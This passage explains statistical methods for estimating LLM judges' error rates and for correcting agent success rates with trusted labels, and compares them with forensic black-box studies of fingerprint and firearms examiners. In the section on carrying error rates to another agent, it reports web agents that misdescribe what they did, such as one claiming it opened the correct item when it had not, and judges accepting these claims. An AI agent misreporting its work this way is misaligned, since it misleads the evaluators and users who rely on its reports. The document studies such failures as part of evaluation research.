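If a single judge's repeated verdicts on an item were independent given the item's true label, they could replace verdicts from several raters. Three verdicts per item would then be enough to estimate the judge's error rates, a condition that *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, a paper on medical tests, calls the "Rule of Three". The number of "yes" verdicts per item would follow one binomial distribution for positive items and another for negative ones.

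Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models that checked answers to reasoning questions. Each model judged 250 items ten times under three versions of the prompt. On the 150 items from the balanced part of the benchmark, where half the answers are correct, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They calculated this with the formula Kohli used, with repetitions in place of judges.

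The binomial model assumes that a judge's errors on repeated judgements of an item are independent, but a judge that misunderstands an item tends to accept it ten times out of ten. If errors were independent and occurred 15% of the time, this would happen about once in 170 million wrong answers, so the model treats the item as almost certainly positive and misses the errors. Zhang and Martinez compared the model's estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. The binomial model underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42, and its 95% intervals for false acceptances never contained the measured value.

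Their remedy is a beta-binomial model. Each item gets its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the item is positive or negative. The model adds one parameter, ρ, which is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. Estimating ρ requires at least five verdicts per item instead of three, and the judge must still be better than chance. On the balanced items, the new 95% intervals contained the measured false-acceptance rate in 90% of cases.

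Part of that success comes from wide intervals, which on average spanned 53 percentage points. The estimates also remained too low when the verdicts were highly correlated. In a simulation with a total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, the average estimate from ten verdicts was about 6%, hardly better than the binomial model's 3%. If a judge always gives the same verdict on an item, ten verdicts provide no more information than one, and a repeated error can't be distinguished from a repeated correct answer. At lower correlations, the model distinguishes the two by assuming a beta distribution with the same correlation for positive and negative items, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on that assumption.

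Where the judge was at or below chance, the model ranked the items in the wrong order, as expected from the mirror solution. This happened in seven of the 42 combinations, all on the harder items with the reference answer removed from the prompt. The result is uncomfortable because tasks without a reference answer are the ones where an evaluator would want a method that needs no labels.

### Proving that some judge is wrong

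A more modest method tests whether the verdicts could all have come from good judges, without estimating error rates. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has developed alarms that work this way. The user states how accurate each judge must be, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet the requirement. If there is none, at least one judge has failed to meet it.

Suppose two judges each grade 100 transcripts, and each must have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%. If P transcripts are truly successful, a judge who meets both requirements must pass at least 0.8P transcripts and at most P + 0.2(100 − P), which equals 20 + 0.8P. One judge passes 20 transcripts, so P can be no more than 25. The other passes 60, so P must be at least 50. P cannot meet both limits, so at least one judge falls short of the requirements. The evaluator needs only the two totals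 to show this. Comparing the judges item by item gives tighter limits, because on every yes/no item where they disagree, one of them is wrong.

This reasoning doesn't assume independence, and it never raises a false alarm if every item has one correct answer under one definition. Two judges with different definitions, like the classifiers that disagreed about what counts as acknowledging a hint, can trigger the alarm even if each applies its own definition perfectly. The alarm also doesn't identify which judge is faulty.

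The alarm does not detect errors that the judges share. If both judges pass the same 60 transcripts, both would be perfectly accurate under an answer key that marks only those 60 as successes, even if the agent succeeded on only ten. The lack of an alarm is therefore no evidence that the judges are accurate, and the alarm is least likely to go off when the judges are similar models.

### Peer prediction

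Peer prediction comes from economics, where the problem is to reward people for honest and careful reports that nobody can check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 to pay each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Simply paying for agreement would not work, since everyone could say "yes" to everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh later proposed a version for people who judge many items, which subtracts the agreement that arises without looking at them:

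score = P(same verdict on the same item) − P(same verdict on different items)

Someone who always says "yes" scores zero, because the two terms are equal. For yes/no verdicts, the score is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa, and it equals twice the covariance from the three-rater calculation. If errors are conditionally independent, two raters' expected score is therefore

2π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

As long as the other rater is better than chance, a rater can raise this score only by increasing J, that is, by judging more accurately. An evaluator can also use the score to rank judges without labels by comparing each with the same peer. In the earlier example, A scores 0.147 against C and B scores 0.126, which ranks A and B correctly.

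The incentive rewards the wrong judgements when raters share a cue that is easier to detect than the truth. Suppose that half the answers are long, C accepts exactly those, and length is unrelated to quality. A rater who also accepts the long answers will score 0.5 against C, the highest possible value, while a careful rater who ignores length will score about zero. Payment doesn't motivate an LLM judge, but a developer could train one on this score, which would train it to imitate the biases its peers share.

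## Correcting scores with a small set of trusted labels

Every method in the previous section needed some assumption about how the raters' errors are related. If the goal is to estimate a rate, such as the share of tasks that an agent completed, a few hundred trusted labels can replace most of those assumptions. An LLM judge scores all the transcripts, experts label a small number of them, and a formula combines the judge's scores with the experts' labels.

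### The Rogan-Gladen correction

For any judge, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's index,

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 48% of an agent's transcripts. The true rate is then (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70, or 40%. The uncorrected figure is eight percentage points too high because the judge wrongly accepts 12% of all transcripts and wrongly rejects only 4%.

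In practice the evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from labelled transcripts, which makes the result less certain. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²t(1 − t)/n₀] / J²

Here q is the pass rate observed over M transcripts, π is the true rate, s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and J is s + t − 1, as in the previous section. The evaluator estimates s from n₁ labelled successes and t from n₀ labelled failures.

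In the example, suppose the judge reads 1,000 transcripts. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the 95% interval around 40% would extend 4.4 percentage points either way. If the error rates are estimated from 80 labelled successes and 120 labelled failures, it widens to 8.4 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 48%. Having the judge read an unlimited number of transcripts would narrow this only to 7.2 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain. A small J widens all of these intervals, since the formula divides by J squared.

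An evaluator could instead ignore the judge, have experts label 200 of the agent's transcripts drawn at random, and count the successes. The interval would be 6.8 points either way, so the judge has added no precision. Choi and colleagues compared calibrating a judge with counting successes directly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with each of eight models judging the answers of the other seven. Calibration took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, even with the best possible mix of labelled successes and failures. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it did not take fewer labels for any pair.

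A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many labels as counting directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which would have needed about 30% fewer labels than counting directly.

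The correction is more attractive if an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later agent. New agents then require no extra labels, but the measured error rates may not be accurate for them.

### Carrying error rates to another agent

Suppose a new agent also completes 40% of its tasks but writes longer transcripts, on which the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.6. The judge now passes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%, of the transcripts. An evaluator who still uses the old error rates will report (0.36 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 23%, which is much further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 36%.

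Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error for any change in the judge's error rates:

bias = [π(s* − s) + (1 − π)(t − t*)] / J

Here s and t are the sensitivity and specificity from the calibration transcripts, J is calculated from them, and s* and t* are the judge's actual rates on the new agent's transcripts. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.9)/0.7, or −17 points. A second agent that completes 30% of its tasks, but writes transcripts like those used for calibration, would get a correct estimate of 30% and rank above the better agent. The ranking of two agents reverses whenever the difference between their biases favours the weaker one and exceeds the difference between their true rates. This can happen even if the agents' identities are hidden from the judge.

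Real judges' error rates do change. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with expert labels of success or failure on 1,302 transcripts. The transcripts came from web agents built on four language models and tested on five benchmarks. For every judge, at least 30% of the transcripts it passed were ones the experts had marked as failures. The judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, an agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened an item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. An agent that makes such claims more often will get more undeserved passes.

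The table shows results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o's published precision and recall imply a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 76% over all four agents. The last column shows the results after a Rogan-Gladen correction using those two figures.

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, judge | Judge, corrected |
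|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 6% |

The judge wrongly ranks Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, and the correction cannot fix this because applying the same two error rates to every agent stretches and shifts all the scores in the same way, which preserves their order. The corrected scores are right on average, since the error rates come from these same transcripts, but Llama 3.3's score ends up much further from the experts' figure than before. With only 76 to 78 transcripts per agent, chance explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the judge passed 21 of Llama's transcripts where the pooled error rates predict 29, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

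Moving to another benchmark can have an even larger effect. On WorkArena++, where office tasks require several steps of planning, the same judge's sensitivity was only 56%, and its specificity works out at 94%. The judge passed 13% of the transcripts, close to the experts' 15%. Correcting that 13% with the error rates from WebArena would give a success rate of −16%.

Transcript length may be one reason for such changes. In an analysis of the AgentRewardBench data, mentioned in the previous section, three judges' sensitivity fell on long transcripts. The fall was steepest for a judge called AER (84% to 18%) and smallest for GPT-4o mini (88% to 48%). In the same analysis, calibrating the judges on all agents but one and correcting the remaining agent's score left biases ranging from +10 to −19 points. Ameur and colleagues point out that the analysis does not show that length alone caused the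 fall in sensitivity. The results Lù and colleagues report by benchmark point in the same direction, though, as every judge was less sensitive on WorkArena++ than on WebArena.

Ameur and colleagues also tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave it the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration transcripts, so the only remaining problem was that other agents' transcripts differed from these. Over 250 repetitions, the largest bias was 24.5 points, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly. The simulation shows how badly the correction can fail when agents' transcripts differ, but not how often real agents' transcripts differ that much. The researchers say a test with real agents and live judges is still needed.

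One remedy is to measure error rates separately for groups of similar transcripts, but each group then needs labelled successes and labelled failures. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the groups that had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures covered only 21% of the new agent's transcripts. With 4,800 labels they covered about 80%, and the corrected rate was still wrong by 7.7 points on average.

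### Labelling a random sample of the new agent's transcripts

An evaluator who can get some labels for each agent doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the most widely used method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts over all of an agent's transcripts, has experts label a random sample of them, and adds the sample's average difference, label minus verdict. Suppose the judge passes 48% of 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 200, it passes 50% and the experts pass 41%. The judge's pass rate is nine points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 48% − 9%, or 39%.

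The method estimates the judge's average error on this agent directly from the random sample, so it doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge is poor, the differences between its scores and the trusted labels vary more and the interval is wider, but the estimate is still right on average.

A very poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. The usual refinement therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) explains that the best weight guarantees a variance no higher than without a judge. Estimating that weight from few labels adds some uncertainty. The next table compares the methods for the two agents above, which both complete 40% of their tasks. It assumes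 200 labels and an unlimited number of verdicts, and the Rogan-Gladen row uses labels from the first agent for both agents.

| Method | First agent (sensitivity 0.9) | New agent (sensitivity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40% ± 6.8 | 40% ± 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 40% ± 7.2 | 23% ± 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 40% ± 4.9 | 40% ± 6.2 |

Even for the first agent, prediction-powered inference gives a much narrower interval than the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same 200 labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses the number of labelled transcripts that were successes. In large samples, prediction-powered inference is equivalent to averaging the direct count and the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with more weight on the more precise one.

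Augmented inverse-probability weighting, which James Robins and colleagues described in 1994, extends the idea to samples in which some transcripts are more likely to get a label than others. A statistical model first predicts the probability that each transcript is a success, using the judge's verdict and anything else the evaluator knows about it. Each transcript then contributes

prediction + (label − prediction) / (probability of being labelled)

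The second term applies only if the transcript has a label, and the estimate is the average over all transcripts. If every transcript has the same chance of a label and the prediction is the judge's verdict, the method is prediction-powered inference.

The result does not depend on a good judge, as an example with one transcript shows. Suppose an agent failed a task but the model predicts success with probability 0.9, and the transcript has a 10% chance of getting a label. Nine times out of ten it has no label and contributes 0.9. One time out of ten it has a label and contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.1, or −8.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, the correct value for a failure. The average would be zero with any other prediction too, but a bad prediction widens the interval because it causes large swings like the one from 0.9 to −8.1.

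The protection comes from how the evaluator chose the sample. Zhang and Martinez make the same point when they compare these methods with latent class models, which depend on assumptions about how the judge errs. The evaluator must choose transcripts to label at random, giving every transcript a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the model's prediction for a transcript must not have used that transcript's label. Labels for transcripts chosen because someone found them interesting or users complained about them do not qualify, however many there are.

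In the four-agent simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the bias of audits of this kind stayed below 0.3 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. In the test with 48 groups, labelling a random 12% of the new agent's transcripts gave an average error of about two points. The paper doesn't give the number of transcripts in that test, so 12% could be more or fewer than the 4,800 labels that did worse.

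These methods correct estimated rates but provide little information about any particular transcript. Zhang and Martinez found the same limitation when they added some labels to a latent class model. When the judge hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the labels improved the estimated prevalence but not the classification of individual items.

### Spending a labelling budget

Expert labels are most informative for transcripts whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The ideal probability of labelling a transcript is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is its predicted probability of success. The square root is 0.5 for a transcript with a 50% chance of success and 0.22 for one with a 95% chance, so the first should be about 2.3 times as likely to be labelled. Nobody knows m in advance, so Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling a random pilot sample first and using it to set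 the probabilities for a second round. They also set a minimum probability for every transcript, because otherwise the judge's most confident mistakes would almost never be labelled, and the few that were would have very large weights.

The gain from the two-round scheme can be small. In one of the paper's simulations, the variance under equal probabilities was only 7.7% above the ideal. The two-round scheme did no better than equal probabilities with 20,000 transcripts, but came within 1.8% of the ideal with 500,000. An evaluator with a few hundred labels may well prefer equal probabilities because they are simpler.

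Dividing items into groups, or strata, is another simple option. Choi and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers, grouped the answers by confidence and drew random samples from each group. The confidence need not be accurate, because the labels measure each group's success rate and the evaluator weights the groups by their true size. When they estimated GPT-5.5's score on MMLU-Pro with 200 labels, giving each group the same number of labels produced a typical error of 4.6 points. Allocating labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, and the ideal allocation reduced it to 2.4. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than no grouping. Most answers were in a few large groups, and equal allocation used many of the labels on small groups that hardly affect the overall score.

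Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop labelling, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if it is checked once. Checking it after every few labels and stopping once one agent looks better invalidates it. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues with up to 3,000 transcripts, ordinary intervals recalculated after every transcript contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5% of runs, but they are wider.

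Analyses also need to account for related tasks. The same researchers simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they found at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.5% when they treated each repository as one unit.

### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, a judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

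1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes. For the first agent above, ρ² is 0.47 and the factor is 1.9, so 200 labels are worth about 378. For the new agent ρ² is 0.17, and they are worth 240. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better if it treats the verdicts as a black box.

They also proved a limit that applies to many evaluations of new models. If the judge's verdicts agree with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of tasks, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A much better judge that rejects all the failures, but also an equal number of successes, agrees with the truth just as often. Half of its rejections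 are wrong, and it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8.

The theorem applies only if success is yes or no, the evaluator draws the labelled items uniformly at random, and the method is unbiased. The judge's agreement rate must also be at least 50% and no higher than the model's success rate. That upper bound is plausible when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, as with multiple-choice questions. When checking is much easier than solving, a weaker model can be a very accurate judge and the limit does not apply. It also doesn't apply when a strong model judges a weak one. More generally, if the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the evaluated model's, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

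In experiments with models available in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor was usually well below two on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was better than the judge. Stratified sampling rarely changed this.

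Later results from Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. With randomly drawn labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs fewer labels than direct counting only if ρ² exceeds 0.5, the same threshold above which prediction-powered inference can more than halve the number of labels needed. In the 50 pairs on MMLU-Pro where calibration did not save labels, prediction-powered inference could therefore have halved the number at most. Because judge calls also cost money, Choi and colleagues calculated how expensive a human label must be in the six other pairs before calibrating a judge is cheaper than counting directly. These break-even prices ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

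Halving the number of labels is still useful if each one takes an expert several hours. But an evaluator who needs 400 labels without a judge will need at least 200 with one, however many transcripts the judge scores.

A judge that often agrees with the trusted labels does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a judge passes a random 90% of them, the judge is right 82% of the time and has no bias, but its verdicts are useless because they are uncorrelated with the true outcomes (ρ = 0). Even an accurate judge can reverse a ranking if its own answers serve as the answer key. Dorner and colleagues show that if several models get right every yes/no question that the judge gets right, and some it gets wrong, the best of them will get the lowest score, because each correct answer that differs from the judge's counts as a mistake.

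### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

Dorner's limit covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a little bias could in principle do better. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose such a method for cases with very few labels in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together by finding the values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so they restrict each one to a range.

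The ranges come from the labelled items. If failure is the positive outcome and the judge caught 18 of 20 labelled failures, the 75% range for its sensitivity runs from about 78% to 94%. More labels narrow the range. Shen and colleagues chose 75% because a wider range would restrict the estimate less. The true value will often lie outside such a narrow range, which causes the bias.

Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that don't use strata. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. About 40% more labels would normally achieve the same 30% reduction, so even in the best case the method still needs labels. Ranges taken from another agent's transcripts could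 also exclude the judge's true error rates, for the same reason that the Rogan-Gladen correction failed above.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. If the experts make mistakes, the methods estimate the share of transcripts those experts would pass, and more labels only narrow the interval around that figure.

How much this matters depends on prevalence. Experts with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report a 41% success rate for an agent that completes 40% of its tasks. In the first section's cheating example, where prevalence is 5%, raters with these error rates would flag 9.5% of transcripts, nearly double the true share. Comparisons between agents are less distorted if the experts' error rates are the same for both. A true difference of ten points shrinks to nine, and the order stays the same. But if one agent writes more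 persuasive reports and deceives the experts more often, the order can change.

Automated scoring rules can be far less accurate than experts. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own rules detected only 56% of the successes in their expert labels. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer. On WebArena, the rules ranked the GPT-4o agent below Qwen2.5-VL and gave it a success rate of 26%, compared with 42% from the experts. An audit that used these rules as trusted labels would reproduce both errors, even if its estimates were very precise.

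Sometimes the trusted labels come partly from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested LLM judges of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The reported agreement is therefore mostly agreement with a model, as the paper acknowledges. If the judge and the labelling model make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct verdicts. Using only the 15 human scores would avoid this problem, but an agreement rate of 80% on 15 cases would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

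Evaluators can correct for errors in the trusted labels if they have a better source to compare them with, such as a more careful panel that relabels a random subset of the transcripts. The panel might rerun the agent's work instead of only reading about it. The evaluator then corrects the experts' rate in the same way that the experts' labels corrected the judge's, by adding the average difference between the panel's labels and the experts'. If 200 labels give a rate of 41%, and on a random 50 of them the panel passes two fewer transcripts than the experts did, the estimate falls by four points to 37%. With only 50 transcripts, this second correction is very uncertain.

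If the experts' own error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct the rate estimated from their labels. In the cheating example it gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, or 5%. Measuring these error rates requires a test in which the organisers know the right answers, and the correction is valid only if the experts make errors at the same rates on the real transcripts as in the test.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator labelled one agent's WebArena transcripts and agreed with the first on 89.3%. If the two were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be wrong about 6% of the time, but that figure leaves out any errors they share. If experts may share errors, an evaluator can report only the rate based on their labels, unless someone finds cases whose answers are known for certain.

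## How forensic science and medicine measure expert error

Forensic scientists can create cases whose answers they know for certain. A researcher can collect clear fingerprints from a volunteer along with a smudged mark from one of the same fingers, or fire bullets from two guns and record which gun fired each bullet. Examiners who haven't seen the record then compare the items, and the researcher counts their mistakes. Forensic scientists call this kind of error-rate study a black-box study because it measures whether conclusions are correct without examining the reasoning behind them. The same design works for any rater, including one who judges AI systems.

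### Why courts wanted error rates

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed five things a judge may consider before admitting scientific testimony: whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists widely accept it. Fingerprint and firearms examiners had testified for decades, but they had little evidence of their error rates.

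In 2004, after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 193 people, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, and detained him. He had no connection with the attacks. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an internal FBI committee reviewed the science after this error and in 2006 recommended black-box testing.

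The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link a trace consistently to a particular source. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that only black-box studies can validate a method that relies on human judgement. It called for several independent studies of each method and did not accept training or experience as a substitute for measured accuracy.

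### The design

The researchers make the items, so they don't need an expert panel to supply reference labels. They choose items that resemble casework in quality and difficulty, and each examiner works alone. In a double-blind study, the examiners don't know the answers, and the researchers don't know which examiner gave which response.

A good study also uses an open set, in which some questioned items have no match. In a closed set, every questioned bullet comes from one of the guns provided, so an examiner who has assigned nine of ten bullets to nine of ten guns can assign the last one by elimination. Closed sets therefore make false matches look rarer than they would be in casework, where the right gun may be missing.

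The main results are two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners call a match, and the false-negative rate is the share of matching pairs that they call a non-match.

### Fingerprints

The FBI followed its committee's advice by commissioning a study with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on pairs of prints. Each pair consisted of a latent print, like those found at crime scenes, and a clear print taken under controlled conditions. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, of which 520 matched, and together they made 17,121 decisions. The researchers searched a large database for similar prints to find non-matching pairs that were hard to tell apart.

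Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints. Five of the 169 examiners made all six false matches, while most made at least one false exclusion. A judge soon cited this false-match result when he admitted fingerprint evidence against a man accused of bombing the federal courthouse in San Diego.

According to the study's counts, about one in 600 declared matches and about 13% of exclusions were wrong. These shares are predictive values, which depend on the mix of pairs. The National Institute of Justice misreads the 0.1% and 7.5% rates as predictive values, and so reports that one in 1,000 declared matches and nearly 8 in 100 exclusions were wrong.

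Six errors are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. PCAST left out inconclusive answers and calculated a rate of one in 604, with an upper 95% confidence limit of one in 306.

The study left out verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's work. Other participants independently judged the six falsely matched pairs, and none repeated the false match. Independent verification would therefore probably have caught these errors and most of the false exclusions.

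About seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged 25 pairs a second time. They repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). Most changed decisions became inconclusive, and the changes were concentrated on certain borderline pairs.

No examiner repeated a false match, but the retest included only four false matches, so the true repeat rate could be as high as 60%. Examiners repeated 30% of their false exclusions, four times the overall false-negative rate. This suggests that many of these errors came from something lasting about the pair or the examiner rather than momentary inattention.

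### Bullets and cartridge cases

A gun leaves fine marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 US examiners made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Each comparison was between one questioned item and two reference items from a single gun. The researchers made the task difficult by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns with parts made one after another on the same machines. The table omits the few items that examiners called unsuitable or gave no clear answer for.

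| | Match | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

Monson and colleagues calculated error rates by dividing the errors by the row totals. The false-positive rate was 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, and the false-negative rates were 2.9% and 1.8%. Allowing for differences between examiners, they give 95% intervals for the false-positive rate of 0.3% to 1.4% for bullets and 0.5% to 1.6% for cartridge cases.

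These averages describe few individual examiners. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false matches on bullets, and one of them declared a match in 4 of 18 comparisons of bullets from different guns. A court would like to know the error rate of the examiner who is testifying, but the study can't provide it because no one judged more than 28 non-matching sets of either kind. Even an examiner who made no errors on 28 sets could still have an error rate of up to 12%.

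### Inconclusive answers

Examiners called 65% of the bullets from different guns inconclusive, so the error rate depends heavily on how researchers treat those answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 non-matching pairs and declare 6 matches, 24 inconclusives and 70 exclusions. The last column shows the results of the same rules for the bullets above.

| Inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate | Bullets |
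|---|---|---|---|
| Count as acceptable | 6/100 | 6% | 0.7% |
| Left out | 6/76 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Count as half an error | (6 + 12)/100 | 18% | 33% |
| Count as errors | (6 + 24)/100 | 30% | 66% |

How inconclusives are counted matters less when they are rare. Kukucka (2022) points out in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that in a study where handwriting examiners made 114 false matches, leaving out the inconclusives raised the error rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. He also objects that the study counted only definite conclusions as errors, so wrongly answering "probably the same writer" did not count as one.

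The way inconclusive answers are counted has affected the error rates judges are given for firearms evidence. In one study, 218 examiners made 22 false matches on cartridge cases. The researchers reported a false-positive rate of about 1%, but PCAST excluded inconclusive answers and calculated a rate of one in 66, with an upper confidence limit of one in 46. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), the judge relied on the one in 46 figure and allowed the examiner to say only that the marks were consistent with the defendant's gun.

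Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer is not an error, because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. A damaged bullet may carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and examiners who had to guess would make more false matches. This is a good argument for allowing inconclusive answers in casework, but a weaker defence of the reported error rate, because examiners can keep that rate low by calling every difficult comparison inconclusive.

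Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, recommend a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical tests. It involves calculating the error rate twice, counting every inconclusive result first as a match and then as an elimination. For cartridge cases, this gives a false-positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4%. The upper figure is unrealistically high, because examiners forced to choose would surely get some of the uncertain cases right, but the wide range shows how uncertain the reported rate is.

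Another proposal is to ask a group of experts which items deserve an inconclusive answer, but their consensus can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus of exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, divide responsibility for the inconclusives between examiners and items. If two of eight examiners always answer "inconclusive" and the other six never do, the answers reflect those two examiners. If all eight say it about one item and never about the other three, the answers reflect the item. In both cases a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. Luby and Kadane calculate

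r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

where examiner variance is how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners, and item variance is how much it varies between items. They then count a share r of the inconclusives as failures. With r = 0.25, the example in the table has a failure rate of (6 + 0.25 × 24)/100, or 12%. Because examiners judged different items, Luby and Kadane also estimate r with a model from item response theory, in which the chance of a definite answer depends on both the examiner and the item.

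For non-matching fingerprints, r was 0.20 and the failure rate was 4.2%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. Among firearms examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun based on fine marks, r was 0.87 and the failure rate was 51% for non-matching bullets. Firearms examiners therefore disagreed much more than fingerprint examiners about when to give a definite answer.

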